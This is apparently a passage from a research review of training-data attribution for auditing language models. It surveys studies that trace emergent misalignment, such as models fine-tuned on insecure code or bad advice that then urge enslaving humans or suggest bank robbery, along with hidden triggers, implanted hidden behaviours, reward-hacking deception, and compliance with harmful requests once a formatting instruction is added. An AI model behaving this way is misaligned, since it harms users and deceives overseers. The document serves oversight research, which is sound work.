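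Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but no one can compute influence scores from a summary. To evaluate such a model, the European Commission can request access to it, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The provision on access does not mention training data. National authorities can see complete training data sets where their task requires it, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It is unclear whether an evaluator could use either power to trace a general-purpose model's behaviour to its pretraining documents.

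A developer could also keep the data and run the search on an auditor's behalf. The auditor would submit queries or concept vectors and receive the top-ranked documents, which would expose far less of the corpus than handing it over. A developer that can afford to train such a model can afford the computation. But the auditor would have to trust that the index covers all the training data, because they couldn't tell from a ranking whether the index was incomplete. As a partial check, the auditor could choose some documents at random from an independently verified list of the training data and ask for their scores.

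## Whether people can read a concept off the retrieved examples

An auditor who receives a complete and accurate ranking still has to read the passages. Ten passages of 512 tokens, the length Grosse and colleagues scored, come to nearly 4,000 words, and perhaps only one phrase in each mattered. The auditor has to find those phrases, work out what they share, and decide whether that matches the concept's name.

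### Finding the phrase that mattered

Attribution methods can narrow the search. A passage's training loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its influence score is a sum too:

score = Σₜ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lₜ(θ),

where Lₜ is the loss on token t. A program can colour each token by its share of the score, and the auditor can start with the brightest words.

The colours are only a rough guide. The share shown on each token is for predicting the next token, so the highlight falls one token early. If a passage matters because it trains the model to write "George" after "President", the colour appears on "President". A token's gradient also depends on the text before and after it. If the model's attention heads gather the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may be highlighted even though it matters little in itself. Grosse and colleagues learned little from whether a token's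 share was positive or negative, and found the colours useful mainly for locating the right part of a passage.

They also asked more directly what would change if a token were missing from the training passage. The answer differs depending on whether the model is reading the token or predicting it. In the top passage for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the ordinary colours highlighted "of", while the new method highlighted "water" as a token to read and "hydrogen" as a token to predict. In the passage about the man dying of thirst, which scored highly for the shutdown reply, the ordinary colours highlighted "he" and "well", while the new method highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink". These words are easier to make sense of, but that doesn't prove they mattered more, because a reader who already believes the passage is about survival will prefer whichever colouring agrees.

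Kreer and colleagues go further and score every training token against every token of the query. If ten tokens of a 100-token answer are harmful, an auditor could look only at what promoted those ten. Scoring the whole answer against one 512-token passage gives 51,200 numbers, so she has to choose which ones to look at. She also has to read the text around the highlighted tokens, because a phrase like "double the dose" may come from a sentence that tells people never to do it.

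### What crowdworkers made of influential passages

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues gave crowdworkers six of the most influential training passages for each combination of seven queries and three model sizes, 126 passages in total. The workers summarised each passage and described in about a sentence how it related to the query. They found most of the passages relevant. The models are now old, but the task was close to an overseer's.

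The set-up encouraged that answer. Grosse and colleagues told the workers that the passages came from a chatbot's training data and may have influenced the chatbot. They also said that some connections might be subtle. Workers could call a passage irrelevant, but they saw only top-ranked passages, not random ones.

Some of the workers' notes drew strained links between query and passage. One linked a physics question about firing a bullet to a text about photography, because photographers also take "shots". Another linked the measurement of consumer prices to technical reports on the inflation of lava flows. For the four simplest queries, workers called 1 of 24 passages unrelated for the largest model, 4 of 24 for the middle one and none for the smallest. Because workers could nearly always find a link, their judgments are only weak evidence that the ranking is right. They also judged one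 passage at a time, so the study doesn't show whether they could have named what the six passages for a query had in common.

### Patterns in random sentences

An older experiment did include random text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that turns sentences into vectors. They took single neurons, which are individual entries of these vectors, and looked up the ten sentences that activated each one most.

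For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described someone pulling an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have named the neuron with confidence. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

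Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random:

| Ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 20 of 25 sets | 2 | 3 |
| Most active for a random direction | 27 of 33 sets | 6 | 0 |
| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 sets | 11 | 14 |

At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. The middle row should worry an overseer more, because nobody chose those directions to represent anything, yet their top sentences looked as coherent as those of the neurons. A coherent list is therefore poor evidence that a concept vector represents a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, which would explain why the pattern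 changes between collections.

Influence scores rank documents by their estimated effect on the model, so the illusion may be weaker for them. But Vector Filter ranks documents by activation, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and an auditor who searches a narrow sample of the training data risks the same illusion. The obvious precaution is to search several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that the top texts for each neuron it studied came from at least two parts of a mixed corpus, but notes that the illusion could still occur. The precaution can also mislead when the examples are causal, because a model may have learned harmful advice only from forums, and the pattern should then be missing from other kinds of text.

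### When examples help and when they only persuade

Examples can teach people what a component responds to, at least with images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten people nine photographs that strongly activated a component of an image classifier and nine that activated it least. The participants then guessed which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 82% when they saw synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised for the component, and 50% expected by chance. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With just one strongly activating photograph, accuracy was 73%.

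Borowski and colleagues designed the task to measure the best performance people could reach. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes, so a rough idea such as "something furry" was often enough. An overseer has to tell dangerous advice from a warning against it, even though the two may share most of their words.

Results were worse when people had to judge whether a model was right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods for image classifiers in 19 studies with 950 people. In one study, 50 participants saw ProtoPNet's prediction for a photograph of a bird and the matching prototypes, but not the name of the species. They believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. If 10 of 100 predictions were wrong, reviewers with these rates would accept about 66 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones. The error rate would fall only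 from 10% among all predictions to 7.5% among the accepted ones.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because people who receive an explanation tend to believe the prediction. They had no comparison group without explanations, since removing the species names would have left that group with nothing to judge, so their results don't show how much of the belief came from the prototypes. The bias is still a plausible danger for an overseer who reads twenty documents under the heading "harmful advice". Li and colleagues, who built the *DataDignity* benchmark, also warn that people may be too confident that a high-ranked document caused an output.

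Comparing explanations seemed to help. Participants who saw the prototypes for four candidate species picked the right one 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But this study used only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, and an overseer needs the most help when the model is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested both correctly classified and misclassified photographs for GradCAM, a method that highlights the important regions of a picture. Accuracy fell from 71.2% on the correctly classified photographs to 26.4% on the misclassified ones, about the same as guessing.

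*HIVE* also found that for ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet, people's ratings of how well an image region matched a prototype barely correlated with the model's similarity scores (0.06). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people answer unreliably when rating vague qualities on a fine scale, and that participants did not see the similarity values the model uses. These objections apply more to the ratings than to the task of choosing between four species.

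Even if a method's similarity rankings match people's judgments, the examples it retrieves may not have influenced the model's output. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, retrieved training clips that resemble a music model's output. According to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), their rankings largely agreed with listeners' judgments. But the listeners judged only whether clips sounded alike.

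People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations help them. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), practitioners from high-risk fields liked the idea of understanding a model through its training data. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) used interviews and a survey to find out what users want from attribution. Neither study measured whether attribution improved people's decisions. Participants in *HIVE* would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, even though the explanations had often failed to help them.

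### Groups, labels and contrasts

Several aids could make a long ranking easier to read, but each can add errors of its own.

One option is to group the documents by sparse autoencoder feature, as Kowal and colleagues did. Adding up influence within each group favours common features. A feature that appears in 1,000 documents with an average score of 0.1 gets a total of 100, while one that appears in 20 documents with an average of 2 gets 40. Averaging instead would rank rare features too highly when their few scores happen to be too high. A document's whole score also counts towards every feature it activates, so a harmful forum post adds as much to "forum formatting" as to "harmful advice".

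A language model can then name each group, as one did for PRISM's prototypes. This saves a lot of reading, but the name may sound plausible even if the group has nothing in common. Human readers saw patterns in about half of the random sets of sentences, and a language model asked for a common theme will probably invent one too. An auditor can check for this by including some groups of random documents. If the names for those groups sound just as convincing, she shouldn't trust the others. She can also give a second reader only the name and ask which of several unseen documents belong to the group.

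The third aid is contrast. Participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues did better when they also saw the least activating photographs, and three of them stressed how much these had helped. *ARIA* (2026) applies a similar idea to music by comparing the similarity among the top-ranked tracks with the similarity within random groups of training tracks. It also flags attribution methods that return nearly the same tracks for every query. On a model whose true influences were known from retraining, these checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did. An overseer studying the concept of harmful advice could copy the second check by also tracing an unrelated concept, such as cooking. If the same documents come up for both, they reveal little about harmful advice.

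Readers learn different things from a contrast depending on which documents are chosen for it. If they compare influential medical texts with random web pages, they will notice that the texts are medical whatever the concept vector tracks, so documents that give sound medical advice are a better comparison.

Documents with strongly negative scores, at the bottom of the ranking, worked against the behaviour, so they were influential. A score near zero doesn't prove that a document was uninfluential, because documents that the model has learned well can also score near zero.

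Whoever prepares the documents can also influence what the reader concludes. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports a desired claim and leave out negative results from other methods. An auditor can prevent this by committing to a method before anyone sees a ranking.

### An experiment with wrong labels

None of these experiments measured whether attributed documents help people catch a wrong label on a language model's concept. *HIVE* and the study by Borowski and colleagues used images. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a language model but selected sentences by activation. The crowdworkers read a language model's influential training text but had no label to check.

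*AuditBench* (2026) is closer to real oversight, though its main findings concern tools other than attribution. It consists of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them. Some tools that performed well on their own did not improve the agent's audits. The agent did best with tools that only prompt the model, although tools that examine its internals sometimes helped. An accurate ranking of training examples might likewise fail to improve an audit, so researchers should test whether it helps the people or AI systems that would use it.

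Such a test could plant wrong labels on purpose:

1. **Build the data.** Fine-tune a language model on equal numbers of four kinds of text: harmful medical advice, sound medical advice, harmful advice on other subjects and sound advice on other subjects. The harm should be obvious to a layperson, because reviewers who can't recognise bad advice can't notice its absence.
2. **Plant the errors.** Find several concept vectors that track harm and several that track medical vocabulary. Check them on new texts of all four kinds, then label every vector "harmful advice".
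3. **Check the ranking.** Compute influence scores for each vector and run a retraining test on the top documents. Otherwise, a bad ranking could make the readers look incompetent.
4. **Divide the reviewers.** Assign them at random to four groups with equal time. All of them see the label and some of the model's answers. The first group gets nothing else, the second gets the most activating texts, and the third gets the attributed documents. The fourth gets random training documents, presented as if they were attributed.
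5. **Measure the decisions.** Each reviewer accepts or rejects a correct label and a wrong one, without knowing how many are wrong, and predicts which new texts will activate each concept.

How often reviewers reject correct labels matters as much as how often they reject wrong ones. Suppose that reviewers without documents reject 30% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones, and that reviewers with attributed documents reject 60% and 40%. The documents have doubled the share of errors caught, but the gap between the two rejection rates is 20 points in both groups, so the documents may only have made the reviewers more suspicious.

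Each group would need about 100 reviewers for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong labels caught. At the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, 400 reviewers working for an hour each would cost $4,800. AI auditors could take the same test. *AuditBench* found that hidden behaviours were easier to uncover in models trained on synthetic documents than in those trained on demonstrations, so it would be worth planting the concept both ways.

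Researchers could then repeat the experiment, gradually reducing the amount of sound medical advice in the data, to see how many contrary examples a reader needs to notice a wrong label. Comparing the second and third groups would also show whether attribution is worth the extra computation. If reviewers catch as many wrong labels with the most activating texts as with the attributed ones, an overseer who only wants to check a label doesn't need to compute gradients.

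## Finding the fine-tuning data behind emergent misalignment

Attribution is easiest to test on fine-tuning data, because removing examples and training the model again takes relatively little compute. Many of these tests concern emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code that users hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, didn't do this.

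*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ideas for getting money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

### How bad advice could strengthen a harmful persona

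Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Some of these characters are malicious, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make bad advice more likely. A malicious character would also do other harmful things, such as rob banks or enslave people, so the model becomes harmful in general.

An invented example shows why some bad answers might matter more than others. Suppose a model writes as a helpful adviser 99% of the time and as a malicious character 1% of the time. An answer's total probability is 0.99 times its probability under the adviser plus 0.01 times its probability under the malicious character. The last column gives the answer's probability under the malicious character minus its probability under the adviser, all divided by the total probability. This is the rate at which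 the answer's log-probability rises as the malicious character gains weight, so it measures how strongly training on the answer favours that character.

| Answer to a question about careers | Adviser | Malicious character | Total | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An absurd plan | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000199 | 50 |
| A course that is too easy | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.00202 | 1 |

The absurd plan has about 50 times the effect because a helpful adviser would almost never suggest it, whereas they could easily recommend the wrong course by mistake. The same reasoning applies to the code requested for teaching, which a helpful assistant would also write. Real models don't consist of two complete characters, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

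The evidence for personas comes mostly from steering. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after harmful fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In one of the open models that Vetter and colleagues studied, steering with a single feature made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The persona vector for "evil", which Kowal and colleagues used as a concept vector, is a direction of the same kind.

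Other findings suggest that the persona exists before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, whereas earlier work had mostly found them in models that were already misaligned. The change is also easy to reverse. Training Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had created the persona from scratch.

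A single "evil" persona is too simple an explanation, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, different data sets led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that misalignment varies across evaluation questions, and that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in similar directions on training and evaluation prompts. This similarity would explain how training on bad advice about cars can affect answers about money.

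If the persona account is right, pretraining texts created the persona behind emergent misalignment, and fine-tuning examples strengthened it. Retraining tests have so far traced only the fine-tuning examples.

### Why emergent misalignment is a fair test

A keyword search is unlikely to connect insecure Python code in the training data to a model's remark about enslaving humans, because the two are on very different topics. An attribution method that makes this connection must be using more than shared words or subject matter.

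In *Follow the Gradient*, Saket Reddy and colleagues looked for such a connection in gradients. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure answers to similar programming requests and scored each answer by comparing its gradient with those of harmful replies that a misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure answer scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. The gradients therefore link insecure code to unrelated harm, but an overseer using them on the Qwen model would get about four in ten such comparisons wrong.

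Fine-tuning datasets also differ in how closely they resemble the harmful behavior being evaluated. Many standard evaluation questions ask for advice, such as what to do about a pan of burning oil, and models fine-tuned on bad advice fail these more often than questions about their worldview. Insecure code and wrong sums are therefore harder tests of attribution than bad medical advice.

### Removing and selecting bad advice

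*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, reports the most thorough retraining test. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on three data sets about cars, careers and education, each consisting entirely of wrong advice, with 5,900 training examples.

The fine-tuned model answered 44 questions ten times each. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, rated how well each answer agreed with human values on a scale from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. The original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time.

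To build the query, Paulo and colleagues added up the gradients of all these answers, weighting each by its rating minus the average rating for the same question. This gives aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs, which cancels most of what they share, such as being advice in English. The researchers then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, removed some, and retrained the model 12 times for each condition, using four random initialisations and three data orders. The table shows the results for career advice.

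| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

The influence scores correctly predicted the direction of the change, which the harm classifier WildGuard barely did. This is good evidence that some bad examples contribute more than others. However, deleting the 1,180 most influential examples would fail to repair the model, which would still give misaligned answers 40% of the time.

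Training on small selections of the data shows why. With only 5% of the data, or 295 examples, the most influential selection gave a misalignment rate as high as 60%. The least influential selection gave a rate of about 20%, which is far above the original model's, so low-influence examples are harmful too. Even a random 5% made the model slightly more misaligned than the full data set did. Removing 20% of the data therefore leaves 16 times as many bad examples as it takes to cause misalignment.

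Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a model on each. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The rate fell fairly steadily from the most influential tenth to the least, so the scores also give some information about the examples in the middle. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, did nearly as well as EK-FAC in these experiments.

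The researchers built the query from the same questions they later used to test the models, but a query based on half of the questions worked just as well on the full set. Queries based only on questions about the model's worldview also found examples that affected its answers about safety, and vice versa. This fits the idea that one underlying change produces much of the misbehaviour.

A more serious objection is that low-influence examples also teach the narrow task less well. Models trained on the full data gave bad career advice about 95% of the time, compared with just under 80% for models trained on the least influential 20%. Influence scores may partly measure how much an example teaches the model in general, rather than how much it strengthens a harmful persona. Weak learning probably doesn't explain everything, since bad career advice fell by only about a sixth, while the 5% selections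 differed threefold in broad misalignment. But these figures come from selections of different sizes, and the last few percentage points of narrow learning may have a large effect on broad misalignment. A cleaner experiment would compare models that give bad career advice equally often and check whether their broad misalignment differs.

### What influential bad advice looks like

Paulo and colleagues published the ten most and ten least influential examples of career advice, and a reader can see the difference between the two sets. In the top ten, a mobile developer who wants to move into research is told to wait for NASA to invite them to be a lead scientist. A paralegal who wants to succeed in tech is told to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. A customer service worker is told to explain a career gap with a story about undercover work for an intelligence agency.

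The bottom ten are mostly just unhelpful. An engineer with 14 years of experience who asks for advanced courses gets a beginners' course, and an analyst who wants rigorous training in risk gets basic Excel. A well-meaning but careless adviser might give this advice, as in the invented example with the two characters.

Influence scores sorted the data better than a language model's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence did, so absurdity may not be what makes an example influential. Twenty examples from the extremes of a ranking of 5,900 can seem to show a clear pattern even if that pattern explains little of the rest.

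By contrast, when Wang and colleagues compared whole data sets, they found that training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because they scored absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers.

Which examples are influential also depends on the model. Two fine-tuning runs of the same model with different random seeds gave rankings with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. When Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo on data filtered with another model's scores, the gap between removing the most and the least influential examples was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family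 didn't clearly agree more with each other than with other models. An auditor who can't compute gradients in a closed model can therefore get only a rough ranking by using an open one instead.

### When some of the data is good

All the examples in these data sets were bad, so WildGuard had little to distinguish. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. It wrongly ranked a good example above a bad one in about 1 of 5,000 comparisons (AUC 0.9998), while EK-FAC did so in about 1 of 12 (AUC 0.9171). Yet the researchers conclude that EK-FAC filtered the data better, because removing the 20% of examples it ranked highest led to slightly less misalignment.

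This is possible because the WildGuard harm classifier estimates whether an example is bad, while EK-FAC influence scores estimate how much it contributed to the misalignment. Of every 100 examples, 50 were bad and the researchers removed 20. Even a perfect classifier would leave 30 bad examples among the remaining 80, so it matters which bad examples they remove.

EK-FAC's advantage is small, and it depends on removing too little data. If the researchers had removed half of the data, WildGuard would have left almost no bad advice, while EK-FAC would have left a lot. Rosser and Lee ran this version of the test in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained.

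| Method | Bad examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example along with a description of the behaviour. It missed only 163 bad examples, and the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. Using EK-FAC to choose which examples to remove was little better than removing them at random.

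The activation method compares how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on a document and on questions that bring out the behaviour. It removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but left only half as much misalignment, so EK-FAC apparently left the more damaging examples in place. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite. Their query contrasted aligned with misaligned answers, and a less careful query here may explain the difference. Either way, EK-FAC can't be assumed to pick out the most damaging examples without a retraining test.

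Even a rate of 0% is based on only eight questions, with 100 answers each. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so it appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. One such intervention is mixing harmful data with harmless data, and incomplete filtering leaves the same kind of mixture. A retraining test should therefore also include questions that resemble the removed examples.

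### Filtering with the "evil" vector

Kowal and colleagues also used data in which half the examples were bad, but they ranked the examples by their influence on a persona vector. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of their four data sets (opinions, medical advice, code and school maths). A language model then rated how evil the retrained models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the evil score substantially in every setting, and training only on them raised it. For insecure code, the score was about 1 after training on the full data set and about 10 after training on only the top-ranked examples. Concept Influence, which traces the vector instead of an answer, did best on all four data sets.

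The two low-compute approximations, Vector Filter and Projection Difference, did well on opinions and medical advice, where they beat ordinary influence functions, but were much less reliable on maths. In one of the wrong maths solutions, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the answer doubles the 48 instead of halving it. Nothing about this mistake is evil, so Vector Filter, which ranks texts by how strongly they activate the vector, has little signal to use, and it sometimes failed entirely. Projection Difference did better than Vector Filter on maths but was less reliable than influence functions. Only the gradient methods take into account how training on a wrong sum might affect unrelated answers.

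This is the strongest argument for computing gradients, since the methods that use less compute failed where the harm least resembled the training data. But Kowal and colleagues compared attribution methods only with each other. A language model judge would probably have found most of the wrong sums too, since language models can check school arithmetic and a judge separated financial advice from harmless chat well in Rosser and Lee's test.

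The results also varied by trait and model. For sycophancy, Projection Difference was best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suspect that this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, and Projection Difference subtracts what the model would have said anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the methods that use a concept vector beat ordinary influence functions. Fine-tuning that model on insecure code caused no misalignment, so there was none to trace back to the data.

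They then used OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter, the simplest method, gave the best result. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that it ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small selections and better on larger ones.

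Part of this improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data. Toxic conversations are also recognizable from their content, which suits a method that uses only activations. The problem was also small initially, at 2.3 out of 100.

In the main text, Kowal and colleagues describe Concept Influence as the best method for removing misaligned data, but in the abstract they claim only "comparable performance" to classical influence functions. The abstract's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the results on sycophancy and OpenAssistant were mixed.

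### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers built most of these data sets to cause harm. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, describes a natural case in OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released copies from before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

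After DPO, the model still refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. But if the user added "no more than 50 words", it complied 95% of the time. Before DPO, it had refused both versions. Other instructions about length, tone or format had similar effects.

Xiao and Aranguri traced the behaviour with activations alone:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests with such an instruction, which the model refused before DPO and obeyed afterwards.
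2. For each request, they fed both answers to the earlier model and subtracted the average activations of the refusal from those of the harmful answer. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe.
3. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations of the rejected answer from those of the accepted one.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

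This resembles Projection Difference, except that it uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own. They steered the earlier model with the probe before ranking anything. The model then began to comply with harmful requests, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, so the probe represented the right behaviour.

Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in these pairs instead cut it by 78%, but slightly lowered maths performance. For the same number of pairs, the probe worked better than a gradient method and a language model that rated the answers' toxicity, although both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Once the probe existed, ranking all the data with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for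 the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a request for crude, sexual or insulting writing, and the rejected answer refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, it was the other way round. The model had been trained on contradictory examples, and an overseer reading them can see at once which pairs need their accepted and rejected answers swapped.

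Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data, and the ranking also suggested that some of these models were a source of the harmful behaviour. When Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair that involved any of four models with many top-ranked accepted answers, the harmful behaviour fell by 84%. This worked better than removing individual pairs, but different ranking methods selected different sets of four models, so the ranking doesn't clearly identify which models were responsible.

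This isn't strictly emergent misalignment, because the model learned to comply with harmful requests from pairs that reward doing so. That data is much more closely related to the behaviour than insecure code is to enslaving humans. This case is still the most convincing example of a useful repair, because the developers had released the model without noticing the problem.

### What attribution adds to reading the data

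If the bad examples are easy to recognise and a developer can do without all of them, a harm classifier or a language model is a better tool than attribution. It doesn't need access to the fine-tuned model's weights, and it can explain its decisions. Attribution is useful when reading the examples isn't enough.

In tests by Paulo and colleagues, influence scores were better than both WildGuard and a language model's ratings at identifying which examples matter most when all of them look bad. But a developer who knows that all of the data is bad will usually throw it out, so this advantage is more useful for research than for oversight.

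Attribution is more useful when the data looks harmless. Reddy and colleagues ranked the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning collection, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. Removing the top 20% before training reduced the success of an automated attack on the models' refusals by up to 22%. Having a language model judge which examples to remove worked less well. The top 20% included failed uses of software tools and arithmetic word problems, which few people would have flagged as dangerous.

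A judge can miss the problem even when it has an obvious target. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a misaligned teacher model that guides a student as the student writes. A judge removed the student's misaligned answers before training, yet the student ended up about as misaligned as it did without the filter.

Language models are also poor at predicting what a model will learn from a data set. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) asked leading models whether fine-tuning a particular model on a data set would increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. When the leading models read 100 examples and answered directly, their AUC was between 0.48 and 0.65. A more elaborate system reached 0.801. It uses one language model to search the data and report suspicious patterns, and another to rate how strongly and broadly these push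 towards misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines the ratings with how often each failure usually occurs and how prone the model being fine-tuned already is to it.

This system needs no gradients and works before any training, so it is a serious alternative to attribution. Its ratings also helped a classifier catch harmful examples it would otherwise have missed. But when Chen and colleagues used the ratings to filter real conversations, the models improved on most multiple-choice tests and showed little benefit on open-ended ones.

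Neither approach helps if many different examples can bring out the same persona. Rosser and Lee also tried to remove ordinary habits from OLMo 3, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of 25,000 examples that each method ranked highest. For nearly every habit, no method clearly beat random removal, and most habits appeared even when they trained the model only on programming problems. They suspect that the model already had an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any chat data can bring it out.

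This looks like a harmless version of emergent misalignment. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering did reduce. Refusal was also one of the few behaviours the fine-tuning seemed to have taught, and it didn't increase after training on programming problems alone. An overseer might therefore check whether unrelated data produces the same behaviour before running attribution.

### Looking for misalignment that nobody has measured

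An influence function needs a query, so somebody has to notice a behaviour before tracing it. Paulo and colleagues built their queries from answers to known evaluation questions, and Kowal and colleagues started from named traits, except in their toy model with a hidden trigger. Reddy and colleagues found training data that nobody had suspected, but they were looking for the source of a known weakness. None of these studies used attribution to discover a kind of misalignment that people hadn't already measured.

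Persona features have come closer to giving an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, the feature for morally questionable characters became clearly more active at 5% bad data. The evaluation detected no misalignment until 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the main evaluation, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

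However, the researchers found this feature by studying misalignment they already knew about, and they acknowledge that auditing for unknown problems is harder. To check whether they could have found it without the evaluation questions, they ranked features only by how much fine-tuning had changed them on the training data. The main persona features were among the top 100. An overseer could read the texts behind 100 features, but she would still have to guess which ones affect behaviour, and she could confirm a guess by steering only if she knew what misbehaviour to look for.

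Xiao and Aranguri first noticed the problem in OLMo 2 while looking at real users' prompts, many of which had the same format. They then tried to find it again without using what they already knew. They took random prompts and random training pairs, computed the same activation differences as before, and grouped the prompts and pairs that matched. Some groups reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO but obeyed afterwards. A person reading the groups would have noticed that the model had become more willing to do harm, but probably not that a word limit was enough to trigger this. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that grouping alone would have led them to the original discovery.

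## When the training data does not show what the model learned

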